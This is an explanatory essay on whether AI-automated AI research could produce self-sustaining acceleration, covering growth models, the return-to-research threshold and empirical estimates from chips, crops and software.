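# Feedback loops from automated research and the returns to cognitive labour

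## What is the feedback loop, and what are returns to cognitive labour?

AI research is mostly work that people do at computers. They choose questions, write code, train small trial versions of a model and interpret the results. AI systems have begun to take over parts of this work, which creates a feedback loop in which AI systems do research that leads to better AI systems, and those systems do more research. Many technologies contribute to their own development, and engineers have used computers to design computers for decades. With AI, the loop might become strong enough to speed up progress year after year with no growth in the number of researchers or chips, or it might fade after a brief speed-up. The outcome depends largely on the "returns to cognitive labour", meaning how much progress results from additional thinking.

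### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

The best-known statement of the idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

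Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), sets out the argument step by step. Suppose people build a machine somewhat more intelligent than themselves. It builds a successor that exceeds it by at least the same margin, the successor does likewise, and after enough rounds the result is as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Every round relies on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good's passage doesn't support that thesis, because a machine's ability to design a better machine doesn't show that the next improvement will be as large or as easy as the last.

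Chalmers himself gave a counterexample. The first machine is 10 per cent better than its maker, the second is 5 per cent better than the first, the third is 2.5 per cent better than the second, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, as Good required, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the original maker. The thesis could also fail if intelligence has a ceiling, or if more intelligent systems turn out not to be better designers.

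In its defence, Chalmers pointed out that the thesis need not hold for ever. A hundred rounds might be enough, or a single family of systems. That is fair, but the argument then depends on how fast the gains shrink over the range that matters, which is an empirical question. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that advocates have not met the burden of proof on this point, because research in most fields gets harder as it advances. Chalmers also conceded that if the argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. Economists who have since taken up the problem prefer measurable quantities.

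### Once round the loop

One such quantity is algorithmic efficiency, written A, which is central to the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). A doubles when the computing power needed to train a system to a given level of capability halves. On one simple measure in the paper, A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, because better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, by that factor.

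In one turn of the loop, an AI system might propose a change to how models learn, write the code, and find that it works on a small model. If the change halves the computing power needed for the same result, the developer can train a more capable model on the old budget. If the new algorithms also reduce the computing power needed to run models, the developer can instead run more copies on its existing chips. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett described this second variant in 2025. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) reprints the passage alongside definitions from more than twenty other publications. In both variants, the developer puts a stronger AI workforce to work on research, and the loop repeats.

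Economists express the strength of each step as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input changes by 1 per cent and the others stay fixed. Suppose a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency makes AI 0.5 per cent more capable, and AI that is 1 per cent more capable finds new improvements 0.5 per cent faster. Over one full turn of the loop, the original gain then speeds up the discovery of new improvements by only 0.25 per cent, because the two elasticities multiply. Earlier discoveries also affect later ones directly, by opening up new ideas or using up the easy ones. The condition for lasting acceleration adds this direct effect to the product of the elasticities.

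### Cognitive labour and what it buys

Cognitive labour is the thinking part of research, such as choosing questions, designing experiments, coding and analysis, whether people or AI systems do it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recast Good's argument in these terms in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked about the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning the extent to which thinking can help produce larger, faster or better-designed minds, which then do more thinking.

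The supply of cognitive labour can grow because there are more researchers, because they think faster, or because they think better. Chalmers distinguished these as a population explosion, a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion, and noted that speed and intelligence can each grow without the other. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's definition of automated AI research, which Cunningham also reprints, replaces each human researcher at an AI company with 30 AI systems that are each as capable as the human and think 30 times as fast. This provides 900 times as much thinking of the same quality. More researchers can follow more leads at once, and faster ones can finish a long chain of dependent steps sooner, but neither change necessarily produces ideas that humans couldn't have had.

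Research also depends on inputs other than cognitive labour. Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute (computing power for trial runs) into a single quantity, research effort, or R. Extra cognitive labour may add little to R if experiments are scarce. If the elasticity of R with respect to cognitive labour is 0.5, doubling that labour raises R by only about 41 per cent.

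Research effort may in turn produce less and less progress as a field matures. The return to research, r, measures this as the number of times a technology's level doubles for each doubling of the cumulative research effort behind it. If r is 2, doubling cumulative effort quadruples algorithmic efficiency. If r is 0.5, doubling efficiency takes four times the cumulative effort. So a laboratory could increase its cognitive labour enormously and still make only modest progress, either because it lacks experiments or because the remaining ideas are hard.

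### Helping, doing everything, accelerating

Discussions of the loop often conflate the claims that AI helps with research, that AI does all of it, and that progress then keeps accelerating.

There is plenty of evidence that AI helps with AI research. In a paper from the research organisation RAND, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that several leading AI companies attribute a majority of their new code to AI, but consider it unclear how much this speeds up AI progress. Full automation is still a prediction, as they know of no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

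A company that announces automated research could mean any of three levels of automation. Ajeya Cotra, who writes on AI forecasting, defined them in a 2026 scale that Cunningham includes in his collection. A field reaches "adequacy" when machines can just barely keep it going without people, "parity" when losing the AI systems would slow it more than losing all the humans, and "supremacy" when removing the humans would raise productivity.

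Progress may not accelerate even if research is completely automated, because a laboratory without people also slows down if each discovery makes the next one much harder. Acceleration does not strictly require full automation, though. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for cases where AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. People may still work in such a laboratory, as long as the speed-up does not come from hiring more of them.

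Accelerating growth is different from both a one-off speed-up and exponential growth. Suppose a technology starts at a level of 100 and gains 10 points a year, until a new tool permanently doubles researchers' output and the gain becomes 20 points a year. The level runs 100, 110, 120, 140, 160, 180. In this one-off speed-up, annual growth jumps from 9 per cent to 17 per cent and then falls, because 20 points is a smaller share of a larger total. In exponential growth, the level is multiplied by the same factor every year, as in 100, 200, 400, 800, so the gains get bigger but the growth rate stays the same. In accelerating growth, the factor itself rises, as in 100, 200, 600, 2,400, where the level doubles, then triples, then quadruples.

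Exponential growth can be slow, even though people call it accelerating in everyday speech because the yearly gains increase. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold, and that even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years.

In the most extreme acceleration, speed becomes infinite on a definite date. Chalmers quotes a 1996 essay in which Yudkowsky imagined AI designers doubling their speed after two years, again after one more year, then after six months, three months and so on. The intervals add up to four years, so speed would pass every finite level by then. Chalmers grants that physics rules this out, and Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for growth that becomes infinite in finite time. People more often use it loosely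 to mean a self-sustaining acceleration large enough to compress many years of AI progress into a short time.

A period of accelerating growth also doesn't guarantee that the acceleration will continue. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and Thorstad recalls a well-known 1960 model that projected an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projection he cites has population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

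### The dispute over "recursive self-improvement"

Much of the public debate uses the term recursive self-improvement, or RSI, but people mean quite different things by it. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, in a note for METR, a research organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, found at least three senses. Some writers count any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic reserve the term for fully autonomous development, in which a system designs its own successor. Others require feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. These senses roughly match the three claims about helping, doing everything and accelerating.

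Clark has used it both ways. In a June 2026 newsletter that Cunningham quotes, he described a "maximalist" version, in which a system designs its successor, and a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI laboratories. A report of the prosaic version could easily reach the public as news of the maximalist one.

The technical literature has the same difficulty. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that terms such as "self-refine" and "self-play" cover fundamentally different ambitions. For example, a system can revise its own answer without becoming better at building AI. Wen (2026), in a survey also titled *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, similarly distinguishes repeated optimisation from improvement in a system's capacity to make the next improvement, and reserves the word "recursive" for the latter.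 Some systems have improved this capacity in limited settings, but the studies in Wen's survey do not establish reliably accelerating self-improvement.

The "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is also open to question. In the sceptical essay *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) points out that an improvement loop needs some signal of what counts as better, and that something has to generate and revise that signal. The signal is easy to get in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. He doubts that skill at such tasks carries over to everything else a system would need in order to improve itself.

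Whitfill and Cunningham ask how strong the feedback is, and whether it is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. They chose not to use "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. Their question is more useful because it doesn't require agreement on where the "self" ends or how much human involvement disqualifies a system, and because the answer bears directly on how capable AI will be in a few years.

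### AI research and the rest of science

Good (1959) gave the earliest version of his argument in an IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. He predicted that once a machine was good enough to design a better one, an "explosion" would follow and people would hand over "all the problems of science and technology" to machines. The handover does not automatically follow from machines designing better machines, because a system could master AI design without being much use in a chemistry laboratory or on a building site.

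Later writers have coined separate terms. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use ASARA for AI that can do the work of any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Holden Karnofsky's PASTA is far more demanding because it covers essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology in general. Evidence that ASARA is near is therefore not yet evidence that PASTA is. Both definitions appear in Cunningham's collection.

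Chalmers pointed out that the loop needs only one self-amplifying capacity, such as programming ability, where systems with more of it can create systems with still more. Other capacities grow explosively only to the extent that they correlate with that one. He found such a correlation more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy.

Cunningham and colleagues include the same idea in their model. "Narrow" capabilities contribute to better algorithms, "broad" ones contribute to economic output, and only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. Algorithms could therefore improve at an accelerating rate while most of the economy changed slowly. In the near term, they consider an acceleration confined to narrow capabilities more likely than a broad one, with the fastest progress in software, games and mathematics, where results are easy to check. But they also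 consider spillovers possible. A system built to raise benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would be valuable almost anywhere. Broader progress can also feed back into AI research more slowly, through better chips and the money to buy them.

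## When does automated research keep accelerating by itself?

Economists studied a version of this question long before AI systems could do research. In Paul Romer's 1990 model of economic growth, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, showed that the record of industrialised economies contradicts this. Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that technology in the leading economies has advanced at a roughly constant rate for more than a century, although the number of researchers has grown greatly. Jones modified Romer's model so that progress can get harder as technology advances.

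### Why human research needs more and more people

Applied to AI, the Jones model is a single equation:

progress in A per month = c × A^(1−β) × R^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort, and c is a constant that sets the overall pace. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = c × A^(−β) × R^λ

The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.75, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate from a given research effort by about 40 per cent. If β is zero, as in Romer's model, past discoveries do not slow growth.

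The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much research progress increases when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort brings only about 1.5 times the progress, because some teams duplicate each other's work and others have to wait for results they need.

If a laboratory with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.75 has just doubled its algorithmic efficiency in twelve months and keeps its research effort constant, the next doubling takes about 20 months and the one after that about 34. To keep doubling every year, it must increase its effort about 2.4-fold every year. More generally, the growth rate of A stays constant only if effort keeps growing, and A then grows λ/β times as fast as effort. Long-run growth in Jones's model therefore depends on population growth, because a population of fixed size eventually runs out of people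 who can become researchers.

The ratio λ/β is the return to research, r. This matches the definition in terms of cumulative effort as long as effort grows at a steady rate. It doesn't quite match when the extra effort comes from the same team working for longer, because the team doesn't get more crowded and progress depends on β alone.

### Replacing the people

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. Suppose also that better algorithms make models cheaper to run by the same factor as they make them cheaper to train, so that doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers. R then rises in step with A, and putting A in place of R in the equation gives:

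growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

Doubling A now has two opposite effects. It doubles the number of researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and it uses up some of the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises with every doubling, and progress accelerates without any new chips or people. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, A keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Since r is λ/β, progress accelerates only if r is greater than one.

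The same threshold follows from an argument about reinvestment. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes a system in which 200 units of input produce 20 units of output. Two of those 20 units are reinvested, so input grows by 1 per cent. Once input reaches 400 units, 1 per cent growth takes 4 new units, which requires an output of 40 if the same share is reinvested. Input growth speeds up to 1.25 per cent if output has risen to 50, and slows to 0.75 per cent if output has risen only to 30.

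The threshold is one only because research effort, R, rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, A. Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general condition, that r times the elasticity of research effort with respect to algorithmic efficiency must exceed one. If a 1 per cent rise in A adds only 0.5 per cent to research effort, perhaps because experiments are scarce, r has to exceed two. If better algorithms make each AI researcher more capable as well as cheaper to run, effort may rise faster than A, and an r somewhat below one could be enough.

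λ and β may also differ between AI systems and people. Trammell and Korinek note that human brains can exchange information only very slowly, whereas a developer can use extra computing power to build larger, well-integrated systems. This could raise λ. Large models might also be able to consider bigger combinations of existing ideas than any person can, which could lower β. Both effects are speculative, but they make an r estimated from human research an uncertain guide to automated research.

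### Doubling times on either side of the threshold

Small differences in β have large effects over time. Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling after full automation takes four months. If β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and the growth rate is proportional to A^0.1. Each doubling then takes 2^(−0.1), or about 0.93, times as long as the one before. The second takes 3.7 months, the tenth just over two months and the twentieth about one month.

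With β at 0.75, r is 0.8 and the growth rate varies as A^(−0.15). Each doubling takes about 1.11 times as long as the one before, so the second takes 4.4 months, the tenth about ten months and the twentieth well over two years. The table gives the total time in months and includes the borderline case, r = 1, for comparison.

| Doublings completed | Rise in A | Months if r = 1.2 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 0.8 |
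|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 32-fold | 17 | 20 | 25 |
| 10 | about 1,000-fold | 30 | 40 | 67 |
| 20 | about 1 million-fold | 45 | 80 | 256 |
| 30 | about 1 billion-fold | 52 | 120 | 790 |

Thirty doublings take a little over four years in the accelerating case and about 66 years in the slowing one. After two doublings, however, the two cases are less than a month apart. It would be very hard to tell from early progress alone which side of the threshold a laboratory was on, especially because real progress is uneven and difficult to measure.

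The ratio of λ to β determines whether progress accelerates, but the pace of the acceleration depends on the difference between them. Suppose λ is 0.06 and β is 0.05. The ratio is still 1.2, but each doubling takes more than 99 per cent as long as the last, and an acceleration that would have taken five years takes about 48. Trammell and Korinek point out that the historical estimate they use gives only the ratio, so λ and β could both be high or both be low. Even a reliable estimate of r would therefore leave the speed of an acceleration very uncertain.

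### Where the model breaks down

In the accelerating case, each doubling takes 0.933 times as long as the one before, so the doubling times add up to a finite total, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 example. With a first doubling of 4 months, the total is 4 ÷ (1 − 0.933), or about 60 months. According to the equation, algorithmic efficiency becomes infinite about five years after full automation.

That can't happen, because infinite efficiency would mean that AI needed no computing power. The equation gives absurd results even before then. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 computations per second. After fifty doublings of efficiency, which take 58 months in this example, an AI system that started at that level would need only about one computation per second, which is too few for any system to do a researcher's work.

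An infinite result relies on the mistaken assumption that λ and β stay constant however far the technology advances. Davidson and colleagues expect r to fall below one eventually, for instance when a technology approaches physical limits, which would make any period of acceleration the steep part of an S-shaped curve. Their example is the human population, whose doubling time fell from about 1,100 years to 40 because more people could farm more land and invent better ways of farming. That acceleration also ended. An infinite result is therefore best read as a sign that progress would accelerate until something outside the equation stopped it. The equation doesn't show when that would happen.

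The equation also leaves out the time it takes to put an improvement to use. Developers have to test a new method, train a model with it and deploy that model before it can contribute to research, yet in the equation, efficiency would be doubling about every four days by the fiftieth doubling.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds this delay and restates the threshold as a "reproduction number", similar to the one epidemiologists use for how many new infections each case causes. His number is the boost that a small gain in research capability gives to later research, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. For automated researchers on fixed hardware, the boost is λ and research gets harder at rate β, so the reproduction number is r. Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues independently reached a closely related condition.

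The delay before one generation of AI affects the next doesn't change the threshold, but it limits how fast an acceleration can build. If the reproduction number is 1.2 and the delay is six months, a small lead can grow at most 1.2-fold per generation, or 1.44-fold a year, no matter how much effort goes into research. Burtsev also finds that laboratories that are each below the threshold can exceed it together if they adopt enough of one another's improvements.

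### Large speed-ups without lasting acceleration

An r below one rules out self-sustaining acceleration on fixed hardware, but automation could still speed up research a great deal. In the earlier example, the laboratory has λ at 0.6 and β at 0.75, and its algorithmic efficiency doubles every year. Suppose automation increases its research effort tenfold overnight, and that effort then grows only in proportion to A because the laboratory gets no more chips. The growth rate immediately rises by a factor of 10^0.6, or about four, and the doubling time falls from twelve months to about three.

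Growth then slows only gradually, because each improvement still adds researchers. It returns to the old rate after a little over seven years, by which time efficiency has risen 10,000-fold. That increase would have taken more than thirteen years at the old rate. Although the loop fades in this case, those seven years might reasonably be called an explosion.

The speed-up is far shorter when r is much lower. Trammell and Korinek use an r of about one third for research in general, which here means keeping λ at 0.6 and raising β to 1.8. The same tenfold rise in effort still makes growth four times as fast at first, but growth returns to its old rate in about 11 months. The laboratory makes about 20 months' worth of progress in that time. λ and the rise in effort determine the size of the first jump, while β largely determines how long the speed-up lasts.

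A tenfold rise in research effort is plausible. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the world's stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers today. This computing capacity has been doubling about every ten months. Even a small share of it could greatly increase the effort going into any one field.

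Below the threshold, long-run growth in algorithmic efficiency depends on growth in the number of chips. If research effort rises with both, efficiency eventually grows at r/(1−r) times the growth rate of chips. With r at 0.8 this factor is four, so if the number of chips doubles every ten months, efficiency would double every two and a half months. With r at one third the factor is one half, and efficiency would double only every 20 months. In both cases the growth is exponential but not self-sustaining, because it depends on a continuing supply of new chips.

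Burtsev's simulations show the same pattern. In one scenario the reproduction number stays below one, yet feedback brings a hypothetical milestone of broad AI competence forward from 24 years away to about 21, and a more distant one from 96 to about 74. He chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so they are not forecasts. They support his warning that rapid progress isn't evidence that AI has crossed that threshold of one.

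### When a tenth of the work stays human

The calculations so far assume that AI does all of the research. If people still have to do part of it, that part limits the speed-up. Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 days, and AI can take over tasks that make up 90 of those days. If AI does those tasks ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, a speed-up of about five. If AI is a hundred times as fast, the project takes just under 11 days. Even if AI did its share instantly, the 10 human days would remain, so the speed-up cannot exceed tenfold.

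Even with r above one, the small share of work left to humans would weaken the feedback loop and could end the acceleration long before research neared that ceiling. Suppose r is 1.2, enough for acceleration if research were fully automated, and that the speed of AI at its share of the work rises in proportion to A. When AI is 1.8 times as fast as a person, its share takes 50 days and the human share takes 10. Making AI 1 per cent faster then speeds up the whole project by only about 0.83 per cent, because AI's work takes 50 of the 60 days. Multiplying 50/60 by r gives exactly one. Beyond this point the growth rate starts to fall, although the project is only 1.7 times as fast as it would be if AI worked at human speed.

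The ceiling depends on whether researchers can work around the scarce human tasks. It is tenfold if every project needs all its tasks in fixed proportions. But a laboratory whose senior scientists are short of time could perhaps run more automated checks, so that fewer results need their attention. In the task-based model that Trammell and Korinek describe for the whole economy, an elasticity of substitution of one half between tasks would raise the ceiling from tenfold to a hundredfold. However, the remaining human tasks may well be hard to work around. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of AI agents that lack "taste", the judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing. Running more experiments is a poor substitute for taste if most of them test the wrong thing.

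The human share of tasks can also fall below a tenth. If AI takes over half of the remaining human tasks every year, the ceiling under fixed proportions rises from tenfold to twentyfold to fortyfold, and it keeps growing exponentially as long as automation continues at that rate. But technological change has created new tasks in the past, and Trammell and Korinek warn that counting how fast AI automates today's tasks may substantially underestimate how far off full automation is. They don't think new tasks can delay it for ever, because people have a finite set of abilities, and machines that match all of them could also do any new task that a person could.

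The same arithmetic applies if AI can improve only some of the algorithms that a system depends on. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI improves only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, total efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such imbalances to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI can also improve the other process. Some improvements also have a low natural limit. If code already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency, better code can at most double its speed. Because AI does best where results are easy to check, Cunningham and colleagues expect it to help more with making models cheaper to run than with designing new architectures.

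## How quickly does research get harder as a field advances?

Whether automated research would keep accelerating depends on r, the return to research, and all the evidence on r comes from research done by people. The best-known estimates come from chips, crops and medicines because the records for those fields are much longer than those for AI.

### Chips, crops, medicines and firms

Charles Jones, whose growth model defines r, later studied how quickly research gets harder. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared the progress of many technologies with the number of researchers working on them. They defined research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. If 100 researchers raise crop yields by 2 per cent a year, and a later generation needs 200 for the same growth, research productivity has halved.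 Reliable head counts are rare, so they usually divided research spending by the earnings of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

Bloom and colleagues' main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The pace held for nearly half a century, but only because chip companies kept hiring more researchers. They calculate that the same doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by an average of 6.8 per cent a year, so it halved about every ten years.

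Other fields show similar declines. In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) report that research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year for seed yields, and at a similar rate for reductions in deaths from cancer and heart disease. They also examined company accounts, where the data are worse but the sample is more likely to be representative. Research productivity fell in more than 85 per cent of the firms, by about 10 per cent a year on average.

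The results for medicine are less uniform. In the *Online Appendix* to their paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) count new drugs approved in the United States. Research effort rose ninefold from 1970, while research productivity fell by a factor of 11 by 2007, then partly recovered, and was down by a factor of five in 2014. One of the appendix's two data series for cotton is an exception to the general decline, with research productivity rising by more than 2 per cent a year under both alternative wage adjustments.

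Research could get harder within every field without getting harder overall, if people keep opening new fields, as they did when steam power was followed by electricity, and later by semiconductors and gene editing. Bloom and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation for the whole US economy, where any gains from new fields would show up. They found that research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

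### Why a steep decline can go with a high r

These declines in research productivity don't by themselves mean that r is low or that acceleration can't sustain itself. Chip research became 18 times less productive from 1971 to 2014, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Transistor density doubled between 21 and 22 times over the same period. That is about five doublings of density for each doubling of research effort, so r was about five.

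The value of r is much lower for crops. Yields grew by about 1.5 per cent a year while research productivity fell by 4 to 6 per cent a year, according to *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline*, the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the paper. Since yields grew steadily, research effort must have risen about as fast as productivity fell, which makes r roughly 0.3. Research productivity fell at similar annual rates for chips and crops, but r is more than fifteen times higher for chips because they improved so much more. Bloom and colleagues suggest that productivity may have fallen so fast in semiconductors because the industry expanded its research so much.

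Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the paper from an American economics think tank, makes a related objection. Chips are about 32 million times as dense after 25 doublings, so it is not surprising that the next doubling takes many more people than the first. This is a fair objection to the word "harder", and Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title. Proportional growth is still the right measure for the feedback loop, because doubling the efficiency of AI doubles the number of AI researchers that a given set of chips can run.

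### Estimates for software

AI research on fixed hardware is software research, where the records are shorter and noisier. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys four methods of estimating r. The "naive" method divides the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of research effort, as in the chip calculation above. It gives only a rough answer and assumes that both have been growing steadily. Linear regression does better if there is enough data. The other two methods, maximum likelihood and Bayesian estimation, treat progress as partly random.

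The chess program Stockfish shows how randomness can affect estimates of how quickly research gets harder. Between 2013 and 2024, its developers greatly reduced the computing power it needs to play at a given strength. Progress varied from version to version, with a large jump in 2020, when they introduced neural networks. That jump would dominate an estimate based on data starting in 2019 but would be missing from one based on data ending that year.

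Deciding what to count as research effort is a harder problem. For chess programs, it could be the people working on the leading programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. Suppose the first group grew from 10 to 160 people, the second grew from 1,000 to 4,000, and efficiency doubled four times. Counting the first group, which doubled four times, gives an r of one, while counting the second, which doubled twice, gives an r of two. Erdil and colleagues warn that such differences are large in young fields, where a narrow group starts small and can grow very fast.

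Bloom and his co-authors had the same difficulty and dropped several cases because of it. They wanted to include the falling price of light, but the decline came from research on generators, fluorescent bulbs, LEDs and other things, and they could not construct a series that covered all of that research. Their published cases therefore include only those where they could match a result to the effort behind it, and these may not be typical.

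Erdil and colleagues also propose that any measure of research effort should at least predict progress better than a model in which effort has no influence. Measures often fail this test, but this doesn't mean research is useless, because a short, noisy series often contains too little information to show how much research contributed, let alone to determine r precisely.

The table compares two sets of estimates, both subject to those warnings. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, collects central estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI for several kinds of software. The other set is three values implied by the appendix of Bloom and colleagues, assuming that doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress.

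| Field | What improves | Estimated r |
|---|---|---|
| US economy | overall productivity | 0.4 |
| US agriculture | overall productivity | 0.6 |
| Computer chess | computing power needed to play at a given strength | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | efficiency at finding the best plan under constraints | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | computing power needed for training | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | data needed to learn by trial and error | 1.6 |
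| Boolean satisfiability | efficiency at checking whether logical conditions can all hold | 3.5 |
| Computer chips | transistor density | about 5 |

Most of the software estimates of r are above one, but not by enough to be conclusive. For image recognition, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4, and it would be wider if it included uncertainty about what counts as research effort. The collection has no published estimate for language models, the systems most likely to automate AI research. Forethought mentions only a preliminary internal analysis at Epoch AI, which suggested that r is at least as high for language models as for image recognition.

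Forethought also gives a rougher estimate for algorithms of all kinds. In a study of many classes of algorithm, the median class became 28 per cent more efficient per year on large problems. US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 per cent a year, so the ratio of the two growth rates is about four. Forethought recommends treating this estimate with particular caution. Nearly half of the classes hardly improved on large problems, so the median is a poor guide to any particular class.

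### How fast AI algorithms have improved

Estimates of r for AI depend on how fast algorithmic efficiency, A, has grown, which is also uncertain. Later work most often starts from the figure in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. They estimated that better algorithms halved the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance every 8.4 months, which makes A grow about 2.7-fold a year. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or growth of about 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year.

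Higher figures come mostly from counting more kinds of improvement. The estimate by Ho and his co-authors covers pre-training, the long first phase in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. It leaves out later improvements from fine-tuning, better prompts and "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools or work through a task in stages. Forethought cites an analysis in which a single innovation of this kind often improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, though only in particular areas.

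The cost of running models has fallen faster still. An informal analysis that Forethought also cites found that the amount of text a dollar buys at equal performance had doubled about every 3.6 months since November 2021. This is roughly a tenfold gain per year, but part of it came from cheaper chips and lower profit margins. The essay uses a middle value of one doubling every six months, or a fourfold gain per year, for both training and running models.

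A newer calculation doesn't show the basic training measure speeding up. Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold gain for matching GPT-2 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, which is close to the 2024 estimate. This gain is for a single level of performance that is now very modest, and they say a fuller measure would have to include how well models do at useful tasks. They list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns in the subject.

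r changes in direct proportion to the figure used. The table below applies the naive method to each growth rate, assuming first that research effort doubles every year and then that it doubles every six months.

| Source of the growth rate | A doubles every | r if effort doubles yearly | r if effort doubles every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and co-authors, slow end of range | 14.3 months | 0.8 | 0.4 |
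| Cunningham and co-authors, matching GPT-2 | 8.9 months | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Ho and co-authors, central estimate | 8.4 months | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Forethought, middle value | 6 months | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Ho and co-authors, fast end of range | 4.5 months | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Cost of running models | 3.6 months | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Image recognition is a real example of this problem. The estimate of 1.4 uses Epoch AI's finding that efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. OpenAI had earlier found that training efficiency doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. If research effort grew at the same rate in both periods, the slower figure would lower r to about 0.8, which is below the threshold.

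### Researchers and computing power grew together

The two right-hand columns of the table differ only in the assumed growth rate of research effort, and nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth for AI. While the number of AI researchers was rising, companies were also buying far more computing power. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computing power used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year, doubling every six months or faster. Computing power for experiments, which is used directly to find better algorithms, may have grown at a similar rate.

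Suppose that the number of researchers doubled every year, experimental compute doubled every six months, and algorithmic efficiency doubled every 8.4 months. If progress came entirely from the researchers, r is 1.4. If it came entirely from the experiments, r is 0.7. If both contributed equally, effort grew by 1.5 doublings a year and r is about 0.95. All three explanations fit the data equally well. More years of data wouldn't help if both inputs kept growing at these rates, because an analyst can separate their effects only if one speeds up or slows down without the other.

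This weakens the case for acceleration in two ways. Estimates of r that count only researchers are too high, because the progress came partly from computing power. And if experiments matter that much, r has to exceed a threshold higher than one, unless better algorithms also greatly reduce the computing power that experiments need.

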